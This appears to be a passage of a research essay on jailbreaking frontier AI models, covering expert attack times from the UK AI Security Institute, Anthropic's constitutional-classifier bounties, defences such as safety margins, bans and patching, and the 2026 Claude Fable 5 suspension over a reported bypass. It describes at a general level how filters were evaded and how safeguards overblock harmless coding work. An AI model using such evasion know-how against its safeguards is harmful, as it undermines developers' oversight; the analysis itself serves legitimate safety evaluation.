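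A tester can check an explanation from outside, as Yu and Ye did, by removing the part that supposedly matters and keeping everything else. Larger effects take fewer queries to detect. For a drop from 61 to 10 per cent on one request, about 15 tries with each version would usually be enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as that of authority in the 2026 persuasion experiment, a rise from 25 to 35 per cent, a tester would need about 330 tries with each version. At one query a minute, that would take a hobbyist 11 hours. Practitioners can therefore check their beliefs about large effects fairly easily, but their beliefs about small ones will mostly be guesses.

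### Whether this applies to closed systems

A practitioner could reply that most people don't attack open models. The largest model in Angell and colleagues' study had 70 billion weights, and the largest whose internals Ye and colleagues examined had about 120 billion. Leading commercial models may represent text differently, and they often run behind filters.

This objection is fair for the studies of representations but weaker for the rest. The experiments on persuasion, random alterations and removing components all used commercial models. Removing the imitated style also reduced success on all six of Ye and colleagues' targets, four of which were closed. It is still unknown whether the same internal confusion causes the effect in those four.

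Filters are a bigger problem for these explanations. Researchers often study models with fewer safeguards than ordinary users face. Hughes and colleagues, for example, switched off Gemini's optional safety filter. When FAR.AI sent its plain requests to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system blocked all of them before the model wrote anything, so the model's training objectives and its response to flattery can't explain those refusals.

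Mismatched generalisation could still apply to a filter. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter less capable than the model behind it may fail to recognise a harmful request in a form that only the model understands. Competing objectives is a less natural explanation, because a filter that only classifies messages doesn't follow the user's instructions. Skill at persuading models may therefore not help a tester get past a filter.

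## Expert hours spent on heavily defended systems

The hours experts spend give a rough measure of how much skill helps against systems with filters. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems, record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. By the time of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested.

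### Ten minutes and seven hours

In the report's best-known comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Davies (2025) gave further figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work. The last two rows of the table come from accounts of the institute's tests in 2026.

| Target | Forbidden requests | Expert time |
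|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a published attack |
| Later system, six months on | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new attack |
| One model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | Biological misuse | From 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
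| GPT-5.6 | Cyber misuse | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The first two rows compare tests that the same organisation ran on requests from the same domain, using attacks that performed about equally well. The institute says that its universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

But the experts broke the first system with an attack that somebody else had already found, and the 10 minutes don't include that person's time. They had to invent an attack for the second system. The ratio therefore compares using a known attack with developing a new one. Making published attacks useless is a real achievement, but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* goes too far in calling the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement". Davies himself described attack time as "a pretty rough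 metric".

Search times also depend on luck. If finding a jailbreak is like making repeated independent tries, the search times for two equally well-defended systems would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5 per cent of the time. Davies said that his team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so seven hours of its work in 2026 may represent a stronger defence than seven hours in 2025. The times are also for experts only. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer, but it gives no figure.

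The third and fourth rows are the most informative about intuition. The same team attacked the same model and needed about 30 times as long for biology as for other subjects. The team's skill can't have changed that much, so most of the difference must come from the defences. The institute attributes such gaps to how much work a developer has put into protecting a domain, for example with an extra monitoring model. A model's general capability explains little of its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance between models. Somebody who breaks every new model within hours of its release may be working only on requests that developers haven't heavily defended.

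In 2026 the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI had described the model's safeguards as its strongest to date. OpenAI then updated them several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

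The drop from seven hours to six doesn't mean safeguards had become weaker. The six hours were for cyber requests, which are harder to filter than biological ones because so many are legitimate. The model in the fourth row took only about 10 minutes to jailbreak outside biology, and if that was typical, six hours for cyber would be a large improvement.

The institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, according to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI later ran 1,500 static attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because the institute's testers could adapt their attacks to the model's replies and worked before OpenAI had made its final fixes.

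### Thousands of hours from volunteers

Anthropic has measured effort on a different scale, by inviting many outsiders to attack one system and adding up their hours. The system used constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained from a "constitution". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such a constitution as rules for which content to protect and which to allow. A language model uses the rules to write many example messages that the filters learn from.

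*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test, a closed bounty programme. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype filters. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could use any method. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten questions, but nobody found one.

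Anthropic considered the prototype impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. In February 2025 the company put a less restrictive version online for a week as a public challenge. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people passed all eight levels. Only one used a universal jailbreak, while another came close to doing so and two used different methods for different questions.

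The bounty programme paid its full reward only for a universal jailbreak, but participants could pass every level of the public challenge without one. The public challenge also covered a narrower subject and had looser filters. The counts are too small to show that the looser filters let the attack through. If people find universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, there is a 44 per cent chance that 3,000 hours will produce none.

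The hours were also spread over many people, averaging about 16 per person in the closed programme and about 11 in the public one. An attack that takes 40 hours of learning about one system would be out of reach for most of these people, however many took part. Davies reports that his small team found a number of attacks on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and helped fix them. His team may have tested different versions of the classifiers, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that practice on many defended systems matters more than a large total of hours.

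Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The earlier output filter assessed only the model's reply, so attackers could get past it with replies that looked harmless unless read together with the prompt. The new filter assesses the two together. A first check, which uses little compute and relies partly on the model's internal representations, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the first programme provided because testers spent fewer hours. At 95 per cent confidence, it rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, compared with one per 1,000 hours for the prototype.

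The public challenge also led to an argument about what volunteers should get for their work. It opened without a cash prize. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour spent, but nearly all of the 339 participants got nothing. Anthropic's refusal to release the data was one of Pliny's reasons for not taking part.

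The participants' failed prompts were useful to Anthropic, which could train better filters on them. Publishing them would have given outside researchers a record of failures, which most accounts of jailbreaking lack. But the same data contained attacks that had worked on questions about chemical weapons, which was a reason to withhold it.

### Making practice less useful

Strong filters block more attacks, and some defences also make it harder to learn from a failed attempt. The simplest such defence is a uniform refusal, which gives the same reply to an attempt that nearly worked as to a hopeless one.

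Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a further obstacle, which the company calls a safety margin. To catch more dangerous requests, Anthropic has the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 also block many requests that resemble dangerous ones but are probably harmless. This margin should also interfere with a tester's experiments. If the classifiers block all the harmless questions near the forbidden one, a tester can't use those questions to map the defence the way one of Li and colleagues' professionals did. And a tester who does get a message through may have reached only the margin, where the answers aren't dangerous.

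When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester therefore knows that the filter, not the model, stopped the message, which many systems hide. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, also points out in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that whether the system refuses at all can reveal which subjects the developer thinks are dangerous.

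Account bans work differently, by limiting the number of failures. Suppose each query has a chance p of success and a chance b of getting the account banned. Then

P(success before a ban) = p / (p + b).

With p at 0.1 per cent and b at 1 per cent, the tester succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Without bans, the same tester could reach 95 per cent by making about 3,000 queries. With bans, persistence can't make up for a lack of skill, because a tester can improve the odds only by raising p or by looking less suspicious. Raising p to 1 per cent gives an even chance of success. Bans should therefore make a good first guess more valuable, whether it comes from intuition, written knowledge or rehearsal on another system. How well bans work depends on the operator's ability to recognise the same person behind a new account. Official testers who work with the developer presumably don't have to worry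 about bans, so they may need fewer hours than an ordinary attacker would.

Patches between attempts make old lessons unreliable. If a prompt that worked on Monday fails on Tuesday, the tester can't tell whether the cause is chance, a small change in wording or a new filter. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study attacks and block them. Patching has limits, because each round of the GPT-5.6 tests still produced universal jailbreaks. Developers also can't patch a model once they have published its weights, since people run their own copies.

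None of these measures stops a search that can work with very little feedback. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

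Three days later the US Commerce Department banned access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers said they had jailbroken the model.

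Anthropic showed the report to Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and they used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. She considers this "not a guardrail bypass" but the ordinary work of defending software.

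Anthropic agrees with most of this but describes the last part differently. It says the model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions may refer to the same thing, since one way to test a fix is to try to exploit the flaw it was meant to repair. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

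Anonymous government officials described a more serious failure, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The two published descriptions of Amazon's report don't support a claim that broad. In the clearest statement on the record, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). His statement explains who made the judgement, but not what the model had done to justify it.

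Each side also had an interest in its version of events. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale and chose the expert who saw the report. Moussouris has long campaigned against export controls that hinder defenders, although she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. The officials had to defend an order that had shut down a product for all its customers.

### Whether it was a jailbreak

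The people involved disagreed about whether to call it a jailbreak. Officials did, and so did Kahn (2026) in Fortune, who reported that Moussouris had found it easy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it was a narrow bypass and not a full jailbreak, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Moussouris rejected the term "jailbreak" altogether.

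Whether "jailbreak" is the right term depends on what Anthropic meant its safeguards to prevent. In a list published after the model returned, Anthropic classed fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign and said the filters should allow it. It classed finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and the filters block much of this work as part of the safety margin. It classed writing exploits as high-risk, which the filters should block. By this list, the request to fix the code was not a jailbreak, but the single exploit demonstration may have been a minor one. However, the list describes the filters after the dispute, and nobody outside the company could have used it in June to settle the question.

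The case also shows that skill with prompts can matter very little. The request used no disguise, role play or persuasion, and any programmer might have typed it. The expertise went into choosing suitable code, planting realistic flaws, recognising what a repair revealed about the original weakness and building working tests from the output. A gifted jailbreaker with no security training would have received the same repaired code but not known what to do with it. Li and colleagues' testers ran into the same limit with biology.

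Amazon's researchers used known flaws, so they could check the model's answers, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have. The test was well controlled, but it can't show whether the same request would uncover flaws that nobody has found yet, the ability that worried the government.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks treats the two kinds of expertise separately. One score measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, and it falls if the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the useful answers. Another measures how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the method into an attack. Two more scores cover how many tasks the method works on and how easily people can find it. If the first score is zero, the others don't count. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon method would probably get a zero on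 the first score, even though almost anyone could discover it. The same answer from the same model also scores lower once other tools can produce it.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. In a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks. The main step was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Luta Security had predicted this, and Moussouris objects that defenders who trigger the classifier now have to use the weaker model.
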